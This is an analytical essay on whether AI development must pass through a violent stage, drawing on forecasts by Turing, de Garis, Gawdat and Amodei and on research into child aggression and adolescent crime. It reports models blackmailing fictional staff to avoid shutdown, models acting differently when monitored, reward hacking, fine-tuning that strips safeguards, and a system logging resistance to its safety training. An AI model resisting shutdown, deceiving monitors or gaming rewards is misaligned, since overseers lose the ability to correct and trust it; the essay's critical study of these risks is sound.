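# Is a violent transitional period a necessary stage in the development of machine intelligence?

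## What is the claim, and who has made it?

Since 1950, researchers and popular writers have compared the development of artificial intelligence (AI), or of the society that builds it, to a person growing up. Several expect a period of war, tyranny, mass unemployment or out-of-control machines, followed by a calmer one. The strongest form of this view, the necessary-stage claim, is that machine intelligence cannot reach a safe, mature state without first passing through a violent or destructive period. Other writers answer that people can avoid such a period by being careful about what goals AI systems have and how developers train them.

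Most of the argument concerns machines more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence means a system far better than the best people at almost all of it. Violence here means physical harm to people, or coercion by force or the threat of it. Adversarial behaviour, which need not be violent, means acts by an AI system against people's interests or instructions, such as deception, intrusion or sabotage.

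### Two claims in one

The necessary-stage claim is that a violent period must come and that it will pass. These two statements need separate proof, and a person can believe either without the other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has concluded that superintelligence would probably mean human extinction, according to *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, Chace's write-up of a podcast interview with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. On that forecast, no humans would be left to see the violence end. Somebody else might think a violent period survivable but also avoidable. The word "stage" blurs this distinction because it implies that the period will end, as does "adolescence".

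The two statements also need different evidence. To prove that the period must come, one has to show that every route to mature machine intelligence involves violence. A single workable peaceful route would refute that claim, and even many violent incidents would not prove it, because they would show only what happened on the route we took. To prove that the period will pass, one has to identify a cause that ends it and give some reason to think that the cause acts before the damage becomes permanent.

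"Necessary" also has several meanings. Some people mean that violence will happen whatever anyone does, in which case the practical response is to prepare to protect people from it. Others mean that violence will happen by default, unless someone prevents it, which is a reason to build safeguards rather than give up. A few mean that the harm is useful, because people (or machines) learn only from harm. On this view, preventing a small disaster has a drawback, because they might have learned something from it that they could not learn from any argument.

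The claim also varies in who hurts whom. An AI system might attack people. People might use AI against other people, as a dictator or a terrorist could. People might fight one another over whether to build AI or who gets to own it. AI systems might also fight each other, with people as bystanders. Evidence for one of these does little to support the others. For example, a government that turns drones on protesters does not show that machines are hostile. Most of the authors below worry mainly about violence by people.

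### The child machine, and how developers train models now

The comparison with a child goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), whose version had no rebellious phase. He thought that writing a program to imitate an adult mind would take a great deal of work, so he proposed writing one that imitates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that the child's brain would resemble a new notebook, with "Rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The teacher would send the machine punishment signals, which would make whatever it had just done less likely to recur, and reward signals, which would make it more likely. Turing added that this does not presuppose feelings in the machine. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his method was too unorthodox for this to count as a real success.

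Turing did not think a machine could be taught by punishment alone. He reasoned that the number of rewards and punishments limits how much information a pupil can get from them, so a child who had to learn a poem that way, with a blow for each wrong guess, would end up very sore. The teacher therefore needs other channels, such as plain instructions in a language. This argument, from the very start of the literature, counts against the idea that machines learn only from harm. A punishment signal is also just a number, and nobody need suffer for the machine to receive it. Less reassuringly, Turing expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what goes on inside the pupil, and he noted that learned processes never give complete certainty of result.

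Turing would partly recognise how developers work today. The debate centres on large language models, programs that read and write text and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts what comes next in passages from a very large body of text. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the right continuation slightly more likely. Because nobody writes the resulting rules by hand, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes such models in *The Adolescence of Technology* as "grown rather than built". He points out that the text includes a good deal of science fiction in which machines rebel, and worries that a model might take its expectations about itself from those stories.

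Post-training comes next, and it shapes how the model behaves. A main tool is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error in which actions that earn reward become more likely. For example, the designers' objective might be working computer code. The model writes a program, an automatic test runs it, and the model gets a reward of one point for a pass and none for a failure. The reward is only a stand-in for the objective, so if the model finds a way to fool the test, it earns the same point with broken code. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for earning the reward in a way the designers did not intend. Post-training can also draw on written principles. Anthropic, for instance, trains Claude on a document of values it calls a constitution.

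A growing share of recent progress comes from this later part of the process, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article about an international scientific assessment. The assessment, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attributes this progress to both larger models and "reasoning systems", which use extra computing power to work through intermediate steps before answering.

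A system is aligned if its aims and conduct fit what its developers and users intend, and misaligned if they don't. Training has an order, so one could look for a violent "stage" in it. But developers choose the text, the reward and the tests, and can change all three, whereas parents have no comparable control over puberty.

Turing's better-known remark about control came on BBC radio in 1951, a year after he wrote about the child machine. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, quotes both of his broadcasts from that year. In one, Turing supposed that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, would never die and would sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon*. In the other, he said that people might keep the machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic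 moments", but that our species would still feel greatly humbled. Gonçalves reads the remarks as irony with a serious target, intellectuals who feared for their own standing, and thinks Turing hoped his machines would spread power more widely. That reading may be generous, but even if Turing meant the remarks literally, he predicted a change of control without describing a fight or a peace after it.

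### Adolescence, war and handover

The metaphor of adolescence came from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who applied it to humanity rather than to machines. In *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, an essay from the late 1970s on listening for radio signals from other worlds, he wrote that humanity is passing through a "technological adolescence". He had in mind nuclear arsenals, national hatreds, poverty, shortages and damage to the environment. He argued that a society much less advanced than ours has no radio astronomy, so anyone we hear from is probably far ahead of us and has therefore survived its own adolescence. Receiving a message would show that survival is possible, even before we decoded it.

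A signal from a surviving civilisation would show that survival is possible, but it would be little evidence of how likely it is, because civilisations that destroyed themselves send no messages. In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan (1994) wrote that some civilisations set limits on what they may do and come safely through "the time of perils", and that others perish. So he attributed the danger to power over nature, and thought survival depended on prudence and luck. He also conceded that we have information about the evolution of only one civilisation, our own, and none about its future. That makes it hard to infer a law of development.

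Hugo de Garis, a builder of artificial brains, made the bloodiest version of the claim in a 2005 book and again in a 2008 paper. *The Artilect War* predicts a war late this century between people who want to build godlike machines and people who want to stop them, with billions dead. His certainty varies. He writes in his summary that the war "will" kill billions, a little later that it "may", and then that it is "likely". In the essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, he sees "no way out" of the war.

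In his 2019 article *Will computers revolt?*, AI software developer Charles Simon lays out four scenarios in which machines replace people as the leading intelligence on the planet.

In the peaceful-coexistence scenario, machines gain control slowly and without force, because executives, generals and presidents find that the machines' advice works. In the mad-man scenario, a despot or a company uses the first AGIs to take over, and Simon thinks that swaying opinion and manipulating markets are more likely means than armed conflict. He expects this danger to last only a few machine generations, since later AGIs with sound programming would refuse destructive orders. In the mad-machine scenario, familiar from films, a computer becomes self-aware and attacks its makers. Simon finds this unrealistic because self-awareness would emerge gradually, and the urge to preserve oneself is a product of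 biological evolution that a machine would have only if someone programmed it in. In the mad-mankind scenario, people revolt, and owners and governments defend the machines, as they did in 1812 against the Luddites, the English textile workers who sabotaged mechanical looms. Simon classes that as a conflict of humans against humans. He gives fights between machines no scenario of their own, though he expects machines to compete with each other over resources and status more than they compete with us, and to hunt down any rogue among them.

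All four scenarios end in the handover, which Simon calls inevitable. Simon describes the path to it as "largely a human choice", because people control the process in its early years. This comes close to flatly denying that the violent period must come.

Simon's confidence rests on the premise that a system's behaviour follows entirely from the goals people give it, so that safe goals would make it safe. That premise now looks doubtful. Amodei, writing almost seven years later, calls the training of these systems "more an art than a science". He reports that Claude, when testers told it that it was about to be shut down, sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. Models from other developers often did the same. Nobody had deliberately programmed self-preservation into them. The experiments show that leaving a drive out of the program does not guarantee that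 the system will lack it, though they do not show that a violent period must come.

Oddly, Simon's mature, supposedly peaceful far future also includes coercion. Machines there do not tolerate dangerous people, and they remove the few who cannot be constructive. The claim that "it will pass" therefore needs some care even in the gentlest of these accounts.

### Forecasts from 2023 to 2026

Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI and runs the AI organisation SingularityNET, is optimistic about the long-term outcome of AI but not about the transition. He told Fox News Digital in 2023 that he did not yet see how to avoid "very unpleasant mayhem on the route to the happy place". *Super AGI and the Matrix*, Lanum's write-up of the interview, makes clear that he means economic and political mayhem. Once machines have taken 30, 50 or 70 per cent of jobs, Goertzel expects rich countries to pay their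 citizens a basic income, since they will not leave half the population on the street. He expects poor countries to lack the money and sees little appetite for foreign aid. He imagines half of the world living by subsistence farming and the other half at home playing video games. He calls a film-style war of extermination by machines possible but "quite unlikely".

It is debatable whether this counts as violence, because he describes people in poor countries starving, which is physical harm on an enormous scale, but nobody inflicts it by force. He expects this mayhem by default, though a transfer of wealth from rich countries to poor ones could in principle avoid it. He thinks nobody wants such a transfer. He also says that Western leaders will not start on the problem until it hits them. This is close to the idea that people learn only from harm, but he means it as a complaint about politics,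 not as a law of nature. In the podcast interview that Chace summarises, Goertzel likewise places the difficulty in the transition, and thinks that a superintelligence would most likely be indifferent to us.

Mo Gawdat, former chief business officer of Google X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects, forecast 12 to 15 years of dystopia on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in August 2025 (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). He said that signs were already visible and that there would be a clear slip in 2027. "There's no escaping that," he said, adding that he had still thought people could alter the course when he wrote his book *Scary Smart* (2021). Shortly afterwards, however, he said that it is "completely within our hands" to change it.

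The two statements fit together only if "no escaping" describes the default. Gawdat thinks people could change direction but lack the awareness to do it. He blames human values throughout, because he thinks AI magnifies whatever people already want, and he expects a "human-induced dystopia using AI". Roughly, he argues that AI concentrates power in a few hands, while cheap technology (he mentions a $3,000 drone that can attack a warship) gives small groups the means to threaten the powerful. The powerful respond with surveillance and forced compliance, and everyone loses freedom. He also proposes a remedy, which suggests that he doesn't consider this outcome inescapable. Gizmodo's *The World Will Enter a 15-Year AI Dystopia in 2027* reports that he wants governments to regulate how people use AI, in the way that the law punishes killing with a hammer but leaves the design of hammers alone.

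The dates are the weakest part of Gawdat's claim. When his host, Steven Bartlett, asked why the slip would come in 2027, Gawdat talked about arms spending and lenders' stake in war. That may be a motive for conflict, but it doesn't explain why the conflict would last 12 years rather than 5 or 40. He expects salvation once people hand over fully to AI, an event most other writers fear, because he thinks human stupidity is the real danger.

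Amodei's essay, published in January 2026, contains the sentence that comes closest to the necessary-stage claim in its wording. He believes that we are entering a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". He takes the image from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence. As with Sagan, the adolescent is humanity. What Amodei doubts is whether our social and political systems are mature enough for the power that AI will give them. (He does compare Claude to a child at one point, but there the child is forming its character from good role models.)

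He asks the reader to imagine 50 million people appearing in one country around 2027, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and working at many times human speed. He then lists five worries: that this "country" has hostile aims of its own, that terrorists or other individuals use it to cause destruction, that a dictator or a company uses it to seize power, that it wrecks the economy through peaceful competition, and that the speed of change destabilises everything else. The AI is the aggressor only in the first. He disagrees that misalignment is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles", and he regards the usual argument that capable systems must come to seek power as a vague conceptual case that people mistake for proof. He still calls misalignment a real risk, because trained models behave in strange ways that nobody predicted.

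Amodei treats the test as inevitable but leaves its result open. He says that our odds are good if we act decisively and carefully, and he calls the belief in inevitable doom both false and self-fulfilling. That warning applies to predictions of this kind generally, because people who think a disaster is certain have little reason to prevent it. He also allows that AI may advance much more slowly than he imagines, which would delay the test.

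These forecasters have a stake in what they forecast. Simon, Goertzel and Amodei build AI systems for a living, de Garis was directing an artificial-brain project when he wrote his paper, and Gawdat told Bartlett that he was building AIs of his own. This doesn't make them wrong, but when builders call the arrival of the machines inevitable, they are including their own decisions, which they could make differently. None of the authors holds both parts of the claim in the strict sense, that violence is unavoidable and that peace reliably follows, though Gawdat comes closest.

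| Author | What the author expects | Must a violent period come? | Will it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | Machines take control at some stage | No claim | No claim |
| Sagan | Danger comes with powerful technology | Danger yes, violence no | For some civilisations; others perish |
| de Garis | War between people over building the machines | Yes, though sometimes only "likely" | No claim |
| Simon | Handover to thinking machines | No, people largely choose the path | Misuse by people soon ends; later machines still coerce a few |
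| Goertzel, to Lanum | Economic and political mayhem | Mayhem by default, little of it violence | Probably |
| Gawdat, in The Singju Post | 12 to 15 years of dystopia that people cause | By default; people could still change course | Yes, once AI is in charge |
| Amodei | A turbulent test of humanity | Turbulence yes, misalignment no | Good odds, if people act |

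## Is a violent or stormy stage necessary in human development?

A violent stage is common in human development but not necessary, although writers who compare AI to a growing person tend to assume that growing up is violent. Physical aggression, such as hitting and biting, is common in early childhood, and most children use less of it by the time they near adolescence. Law-breaking peaks much later, in the late teens. Some people largely skip both, and a minority never grow out of them. Comparing AI to a growing person therefore cannot show that machines must go through a violent stage.

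### Early childhood

Tremblay, Nagin and colleagues (2004), in *Physical Aggression During Early Childhood*, followed 504 children whose families were picked at random from Québec's register of births. When each child was 17, 30 and 42 months old, the researchers asked the mother how often the child hit, bit or kicked, how often the child fought, and how often the child bullied others. Each answer scored 0 for "never", 1 for "sometimes" or 2 for "often", for a total between 0 and 6. The researchers then used a statistical model to group children whose scores changed in similar ways over time. They tried two to five groups, and three fitted best. About 28 per cent of the children showed little or no physical aggression, about 58 per cent a modest and rising amount, and about 14 per cent a high and rising amount.

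Aggression was rising in both of the aggressive groups, so finding out whether it stops requires studying older children. In a six-year study of 10,658 Canadian children between 2 and 11 years old, it mostly did. About 31 per cent seldom used physical aggression as toddlers and almost never by the end. Another 52 per cent went from occasional to infrequent use. The remaining 17 per cent started with high levels of aggression and stayed there.

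For much of the 20th century, psychologists studied how children pick up aggression, either because it pays or because they see others do it. Tremblay and colleagues turn this around. They point to earlier studies in which the large majority of children had been physically aggressive towards siblings, other children or adults by 17 months, and they note that aggression very rarely appears for the first time in a child of school age. On their account, children hardly need to learn to hit. What most of them learn, in the years before primary school, is what to do instead. (The 28 per cent do not contradict this, since a child can hit somebody once or twice and still score close to zero.)

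A child's family, including how the parents behave, also appears to make a difference. In the Québec sample, the odds of being in the high group were about four times higher for a child with young siblings, who are the nearest targets. They were about three times higher if the mother had often been in trouble before the end of high school, and a little over twice as high if she reported reactions such as shouting at or spanking her five-month-old baby. Nærde, Janson and Stoolmiller (2024), in *Modeling trajectories of physical aggression from infancy to pre-school age*, also found that harsh parenting, by fathers as well as mothers, predicted which path 1,159 Norwegian children took. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* recounts one explanation from older social-learning research, which is that parents who punish a child's aggression with force also demonstrate the use of force. But these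 findings are correlations. A difficult baby can provoke harsh treatment, and parents also pass on genes that may influence aggression.

The exact shares are uncertain. Mothers supplied nearly all the information in the Québec study, and a mother who notices more of her child's aggression may also report more problems of her own. Tremblay and colleagues acknowledge this, and that answers to the three questions did not agree very well with one another at 17 and 30 months. The number of groups also varies with the ages and the sample. The Norwegian researchers found nine. Van Adrichem, Huijbregts and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of Inhibitory Control, Attention and Vocabulary in Physical Aggression Trajectories*, found four among 182 children between 12 and 30 months. But one of those four groups was low in aggression at 12 months and stayed low, so the calm children are unlikely to be an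 artifact of the Québec data.

Tremblay and colleagues mention in passing that young children seldom do serious harm to the people they attack, and I would put more weight on this fact. Toddlers are small, and the bigger people around them can pick them up and carry them out of the room. That is why families survive the stage, whatever its cause. A machine that was stronger or cleverer than its supervisors while it still lacked restraint would not have this safeguard, so the ease with which we get through toddlerhood is weak evidence that we would get through an equivalent stage in machines.

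### Adolescence

The idea that adolescence is naturally turbulent entered psychology with the American psychologist G. Stanley Hall, whose *Adolescence* (1904) described it as a time of "storm and stress". Hall drew on recapitulation theory, popularised by the German biologist Ernst Haeckel, which held that an embryo repeats the evolution of its ancestors as it grows. Hall extended the theory to the mind after birth, so that a child relives the history of the species and an adolescent relives a turbulent passage from savagery to civilisation. If that were true, the storm would be necessary, because nobody could reach the civilised stage without going through the one before it.

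Biologists have since abandoned the theory. Embryos do not pass through the adult forms of their ancestors, and Hall's version also required people to inherit their ancestors' experiences, for which genetics offers no mechanism. Sagan's phrase "technological adolescence" goes in the opposite direction, from the person to the species, but it also needs a mechanism, and civilisations have no equivalent of puberty to provide one.

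The anthropologist Margaret Mead challenged Hall's view in *Coming of Age in Samoa* (1928). She reported that Samoan girls went through adolescence with little distress, and concluded that American adolescents' turmoil came from their culture. Derek Freeman attacked her account in *Margaret Mead and Samoa* (1983). He described a strict and often violent society with many troubled adolescents, and later argued that her informants had fooled her. Other anthropologists have since found serious faults in Freeman's use of the evidence. Even if Freeman was right, his account would remove only one counterexample to the claim that storm and stress is universal. A single calm society elsewhere would still refute that claim, and the question no longer depends on Samoa.

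Arnett (1999), in *Adolescent storm and stress, reconsidered*, reviewed the research on conflict with parents, disrupted moods and risky behaviour. He defends a modified version of Hall's view: storm and stress is more likely in adolescence than at other ages, but not all adolescents experience it. It also tends to be lower in traditional cultures than in the West. Little of this concerns violence, since a teenager can be moody, argue with parents and drive too fast without ever hitting anyone.

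Crime is a better test. In 1993 the psychologist Terrie Moffitt proposed that two kinds of offender make up the teenage peak in male offending. *Male antisocial behaviour in adolescence and beyond* (Moffitt, 2018) reviews 25 years of evidence on the proposal. "Life-course-persistent" offenders are difficult from early childhood and carry on into middle age. "Adolescence-limited" offenders begin around puberty and mostly stop as young adults. In the Dunedin Study, which has followed 1,037 New Zealanders born in 1972 and 1973, fewer than 10 per cent of the males met the criteria for the persistent group, and about a quarter met those for the adolescent one. By mid-adolescence the two groups were similarly antisocial overall, but the persistent offenders reported more violence and had more convictions for it.

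Moffitt attributes the adolescent group's offending to a "maturity gap". Teenagers have adult bodies years before they get adult freedoms and responsibilities, and breaking rules is a way to show independence and win over their peers. In a sample of 6,500 young Americans, a wider gap between physical development and autonomy predicted drug use and minor offences, but not the violent offences typical of persistent offenders. This weakens the case for basing a violent stage on adolescence, because the trouble that most boys grow out of is largely petty, and serious violence is more common among boys who started much earlier and often do not stop.

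Petty delinquency is common but not necessary, since some people commit no delinquent acts and still mature well. In self-report studies, more than 90 per cent of young men aged 15 to 19 admit to breaking some law, and only a few abstain entirely. The abstainers in Dunedin described themselves as over-controlled and lacking in social confidence when they were young, but their conscientiousness served them well as adults. A study of 411 London males found one group of abstainers who were honest and became well-adjusted, and another who were unpopular, did badly at school and became poorly adjusted. Skipping delinquency therefore doesn't guarantee a good adulthood.

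Brain development explains part of the peak. According to the dual-systems account, the brain systems that make rewards and excitement attractive become more active around puberty, while those that restrain impulses mature slowly into the twenties. Laurence Steinberg and colleagues tested more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries for *Around the world, adolescence is a time of heightened sensation seeking and immature self-regulation* (2018). The appetite for new and intense experiences peaked at about 19, while self-control kept improving until the mid-twenties. The pattern was broadly similar across the countries, which suggests it is not just a product of Western culture.

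An appetite for excitement does not determine what a person does with it. In *Challenging Stereotypes of Teens*, Telzer, Dai and colleagues (2022) argue from research on the adolescent brain that risk-taking "is not inevitable", that some risks are good for adolescents, and that teenagers can resist bad influences from their peers. Moffitt also notes that crime fell internationally around the turn of the millennium, particularly among teenagers. Puberty can hardly have changed much in that time, so something other than biology must have a large effect on how much crime it leads to. The cause of the decline remains unclear, and some offending may have moved online.

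The stage passes for most people, though more slowly than Moffitt first expected. Between the ages of 26 and 38, 55 per cent of the persistent offenders in Dunedin were convicted, compared with 30 per cent of the adolescent group and 18 per cent of all the men in the study. Moffitt uses "snares" for experiences that keep people in crime, such as addiction, prison, a criminal record or leaving school early. Growing up helps because people can move into an ordinary adult life with work and a family. Snares can prevent that, so even among humans, time alone does not end the trouble.

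### Do machines share the causes?

For AI to have a violent youth for the same reasons as people, it would need an equivalent of the human causes, most obviously hormones, which a trained model lacks. Mossakowski and Grass (2026) take the comparison with children further than most in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, but they accept that AI has no biological drives. They suggest two substitutes. One is the text used in pretraining, which contains human hatred and violence that a model can reproduce. The other is that a system with almost any goal tends to find self-preservation and resources useful. Both could cause harm, but neither would end at a set stage, as puberty does. A system that had good reasons to gather resources would still have them when it was older and more capable.

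A language model learns from something like the written record of the species, but this does not revive recapitulation theory either. Developers mix the text before training, so the model doesn't train on the Bronze Age first and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights last. It therefore has no barbarous period to go through before a civilised one.

Uneven maturation has a closer counterpart in AI training. Pretraining gives a model many of its abilities before post-training has done much to shape how it uses them. In that interval, the model is a little like a teenager whose appetite for excitement has developed before their self-control. But developers have far more control over a half-trained model than parents have over a teenager. They decide what it can reach, and they can keep it off the internet, test many copies, return to an earlier version or delete it. This interval is therefore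 a reason for care during training, and it becomes dangerous only if somebody gives the model access or power too early, or if the model escapes.

Peer status and the maturity gap that goes with it are harder to transfer to machines. Moffitt's teenagers resent the gap because they want what adults have. A machine with adult abilities and a child's freedoms could be compared to them, but it would need a similar want, whether from human text or from training, and its abilities alone do not supply one. Mossakowski and Grass come close to this comparison when they criticise plans to control AI more tightly as it becomes more capable, and they quote another researcher's warning that "Unjust repression often leads to revolution." If machines did come to resent their position, waiting would not help, because society has no agreed age at which it would close the gap for them, as it does for nearly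 every teenager.

That leaves the slow learning of restraint, by which toddlers stop hitting. Post-training plays a similar part in a model, but its effects can be easier to undo. Mossakowski and Grass report that Zhan and colleagues removed a model's protections with only 340 further training examples. Few adults would lose their restraint so easily. Until restraint in machines is more durable, good conduct after training is not a stage that a model has safely reached, because whoever trains it next can undo it.

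So the causes of violence in young humans either have no counterpart in a model or have one that developers can change. The comparison with young humans therefore doesn't show that machines must go through a violent stage, or that they would grow out of one. People who make the comparison tend to want the second conclusion more, because it is reassuring.

### Proposals to raise a machine

Several writers have nevertheless tried to use the comparison as a guide to how people should bring a machine to maturity. Ben Goertzel and Stephan Bugaj's *Stages of Ethical Development in Artificial General Intelligence Systems* (2008) draws on Jean Piaget's account of how children's reasoning develops and on the work of Lawrence Kohlberg and Carol Gilligan on moral judgement. It proposes that an AGI would move from a pre-ethical stage through conventional and mature ethics to "enlightened" ethics. A system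 would advance as it got better at combining two skills, simulating how things look to others and reasoning under uncertainty. None of the stages is violent. Even the lowest, which lacks any consistent regard for other people, does not involve an urge to attack them.

The main objection is that Kohlberg scored people on how they justified their answers to dilemmas, and a person can justify an answer well and still behave badly. This problem is acute for language models, because they absorb the vocabulary of adult ethics in pretraining and can argue at any of Kohlberg's levels on request. The Claude model that blackmailed fictional employees in a test could no doubt have written a good essay against blackmail. A developer who promoted a system to the next stage because it reasoned well would not have tested how it behaves.

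In *Raising an AI Teenager*, the philosopher Catherine Stinson doubts that today's models are growing up at all. She discusses Ted Chiang's story "The Lifecycle of Software Objects", in which caretakers raise digital creatures from birth to adolescence. The creatures play, make friends and move about in the physical world through a robot suit. Models, by contrast, mostly learn by answering questions and being corrected, which Stinson compares to an old-fashioned schoolroom with raps on the knuckles. She suggests that if we did raise an AI well, through years of real experience, it might deserve to make its own decisions as a teenager. Her low opinion of what models can do dates from the time of GPT-4 and is now badly outdated, but her point about upbringing holds up better. A machine can evidently become very capable without anything like a childhood, and may then lack what a childhood teaches.

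Mossakowski and Grass propose raising the AI systems we already have through "autonomy-supporting parenting". Developers would begin with strong guidance and gradually hand over decisions, starting in limited areas. They would rely on dialogue and negotiation rather than control, with the aim that the system comes to hold its values as its own. They would include an AI's preferences in the rewards used to train it, negotiate its written principles with it, and discuss updates with it instead of announcing a shutdown. A system would gain influence as it proved cooperative. Mossakowski and Grass reject permissive parenting because a child machine in charge of something safety-critical could do great damage.

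Mossakowski and Grass hold a conditional version of the necessary-stage claim. They think that continued control is "highly likely to result in an AGI rebellion", and that a different upbringing could prevent one. They argue that control has to work for ever and a single failure could be catastrophic, whereas under a gradual handover the early failures would happen while the machine is weak and people can still recover. They admit that the risks are considerable, and that an AGI's own values might be incompatible with ours.

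I don't think the findings on harsh parenting and aggressive toddlers should be used to support the paper, because nobody knows whether a low reward affects a model in the way that being shouted at affects a baby. The paper's own evidence is also thin. It consists mainly of one case, an AI system called Cade, which runs on Claude and emailed the authors after they had published an earlier version. Cade reported that it had at first needed human approval for every external action, and that over about three months its operator had let it send emails, write and contact people independently. The operator confirmed how the system was built. But there was no comparison system, and the authors have yet to test their predictions that a machine raised in this way would be more stable, game its rewards less, deceive people less and choose better in unfamiliar situations.

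Cade keeps a log of times when Claude's training overrode a position Cade had written down. It lists six that Cade noticed only afterwards, and one when Cade held to its position. Mossakowski and Grass regard the log as a possible measure of the system's strength of character, but a safety engineer could read it as a record of a system practising how to resist its safety training. Which reading is right depends on whether Cade's positions are good, which the log does not measure.

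The most serious objection to the handover is that developers would grant authority in return for cooperative behaviour, and a system that wanted authority for bad reasons would also have a motive to cooperate until it had enough. Mossakowski and Grass themselves cite experiments in which a model behaved differently depending on whether it believed that developers were monitoring it. Parents take a similar but smaller risk with teenagers, who may behave well only until they are given more freedom. The risk is smaller because police, employers and several billion adults of about the same strength can restrain a teenager who turns out badly. A superintelligence would have no such equals to restrain it. The early steps of the handover are reasonable if people can reverse them, but the last, irreversible step would require a way of checking a machine's values that does not rely on its good behaviour.

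## Would a hostile machine become peaceful as it grew more intelligent?

Greater intelligence alone probably would not make a hostile machine peaceful. It would make the machine better at achieving its goals, but would not necessarily change them. People who expect the violence to pass by itself usually argue that a more intelligent machine would see that violence is wasteful or wrong. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists this idea, as "Superintelligence is Benevolence", among the standard objections to worrying about AI.

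### Gawdat's case for handing over

Gawdat's dystopia is a period in which superintelligent systems report to "stupid leaders". He thinks competition will end it by forcing those leaders to delegate to AI. If China hands its arsenal over to AI, he argues, America will have to do the same. He told The Diary of a CEO that once AI is in charge, it will have our best interests in mind "by definition".

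His main reason is what he calls the minimum energy principle. Things fall into disorder if nobody looks after them, as a garden turns into a jungle. Intelligence brings order, and the more intelligent a being is, the less it wastes in doing so. Killing a million people would waste energy, explosives, money and the people themselves, so a superintelligence would not want to do it.

The minimum energy principle in physics describes the state in which a physical system settles, and it has no bearing on what an intelligent agent wants. Clever people often avoid waste, but what counts as waste depends on the goal, and feeding people would be a waste to a machine that had no use for them. A person needs roughly 100 watts of energy from food, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts for as long as they live, whereas killing them would take energy only once.

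Bartlett, Gawdat's host, raised a similar objection. He asked whether an efficient AI would want people to burden the health service or want him to have children. Gawdat conceded the point about the health service and added that AI would not let Bartlett fly back and forth between London and California. On children, he answered that nature creates abundance through more life. He gave the example of a tiger that eats the weakest deer and whose droppings feed the trees whose leaves the other deer eat. The example offers little reassurance about how AI would treat the weakest people, since the weakest deer is killed.

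Gawdat also thinks that a superintelligence would reject a wicked order. If someone told it to reduce humanity from seven billion people to one, he expects it would eventually conclude, as any smart person would, that this was the wrong objective. But smart people already have human sympathies when they reach that conclusion, and a machine might not. Gawdat himself seems unsure that intelligence guarantees good values, since he is trying to teach them to AI. He is building an AI product about love and relationships, partly to show future AIs what humans care about, and he asks his listeners to set an ethical example for AI to learn from.

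Gawdat's best argument is that a single AI would have no rival AI to fight. He expects the competing national AIs to give way to "one brain", and he would like governments to build it together, as they built the particle-physics laboratory CERN. But nobody could restrain such an AI, so whether it was peaceful would depend on its values. Gawdat's utopia also includes force. He predicts that a few people will go on chasing money and crushing the rest of us, and says that "hopefully soon the AI will crush them".

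### Did knowledge make people less violent?

If smart people are generally better people, that might be some evidence about smart machines. The philosopher Leonard Dung discusses an example from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in a blog post, *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* Very few great scientists and intellectuals of the 20th century supported Nazi Germany, so perhaps their intellect helped them see what was wrong with it.

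The scientists who left Nazi Germany are weak evidence that intelligence leads people to reject violence. Many of them were Jewish, and the regime had driven them from their posts, so they needed no special insight to oppose it. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who had both won the Nobel Prize in Physics, were enthusiastic Nazis. Eight of the fifteen men at the Wannsee Conference, where officials coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews, had doctorates.

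In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence has declined over centuries. His evidence includes a steep fall in European murder rates since the Middle Ages and the absence of war between great powers for decades after the Korean War. One cause he proposed is an "escalator of reason". He argued that as people learned more and reasoned more abstractly, they found it harder to treat their own interests as special and began to see violence as a problem to solve rather than a contest to win.

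His argument about war has drawn strong statistical criticism. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2016) studied the death tolls of wars over about two thousand years. A few enormous wars account for much of the killing, so the average over a quiet period is a poor guide to the underlying risk. In their data, wars that killed more than ten million people were typically a century or more apart, so seventy years without one is quite likely even if the underlying risk has not changed. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, in *Only the Dead* (2019), also found no long-term decline in how deadly wars become. He did find that countries started fewer conflicts after the Cold War, but the rate had been rising for much of the two centuries before that.

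These criticisms do not refute the fall in murder, because murders are frequent enough for a trend to show clearly. Pinker has also replied that he was describing a decline and did not promise it would continue.

But even if Pinker is right, reason is only one of the causes he names. He also credits trade, which makes other people more valuable alive than dead, and governments that have police and courts. Both work because other people can punish or reward us. *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010) summarises a talk in which Joshua Fox called this kind of good behaviour "instrumental benevolence". Fox objected that people may be unable to monitor, punish or reward a superintelligence.

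In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) consider two further routes to good behaviour, in which a machine acquires a lasting benevolent disposition or values human welfare for its own sake. They argue that neither is likely to make a highly intelligent system benevolent unless someone deliberately designs it to be. A superintelligence could still be peaceful, but it would be so because of its design.

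### Power and the chance of using it

History also shows that violence can become rarer while its possible scale grows. Modern Europeans are much less likely to be murdered than medieval Europeans were, but they live within range of nuclear missiles. For a machine, the expected harm in any period is its power to do harm multiplied by the chance that it uses that power. The numbers below are invented to show how power and chance interact over three periods, with power growing tenfold from each period to the next.

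| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of either machine | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Machine A: chance of using it | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Machine A: expected harm | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Machine B: chance of using it | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| Machine B: expected harm | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 |

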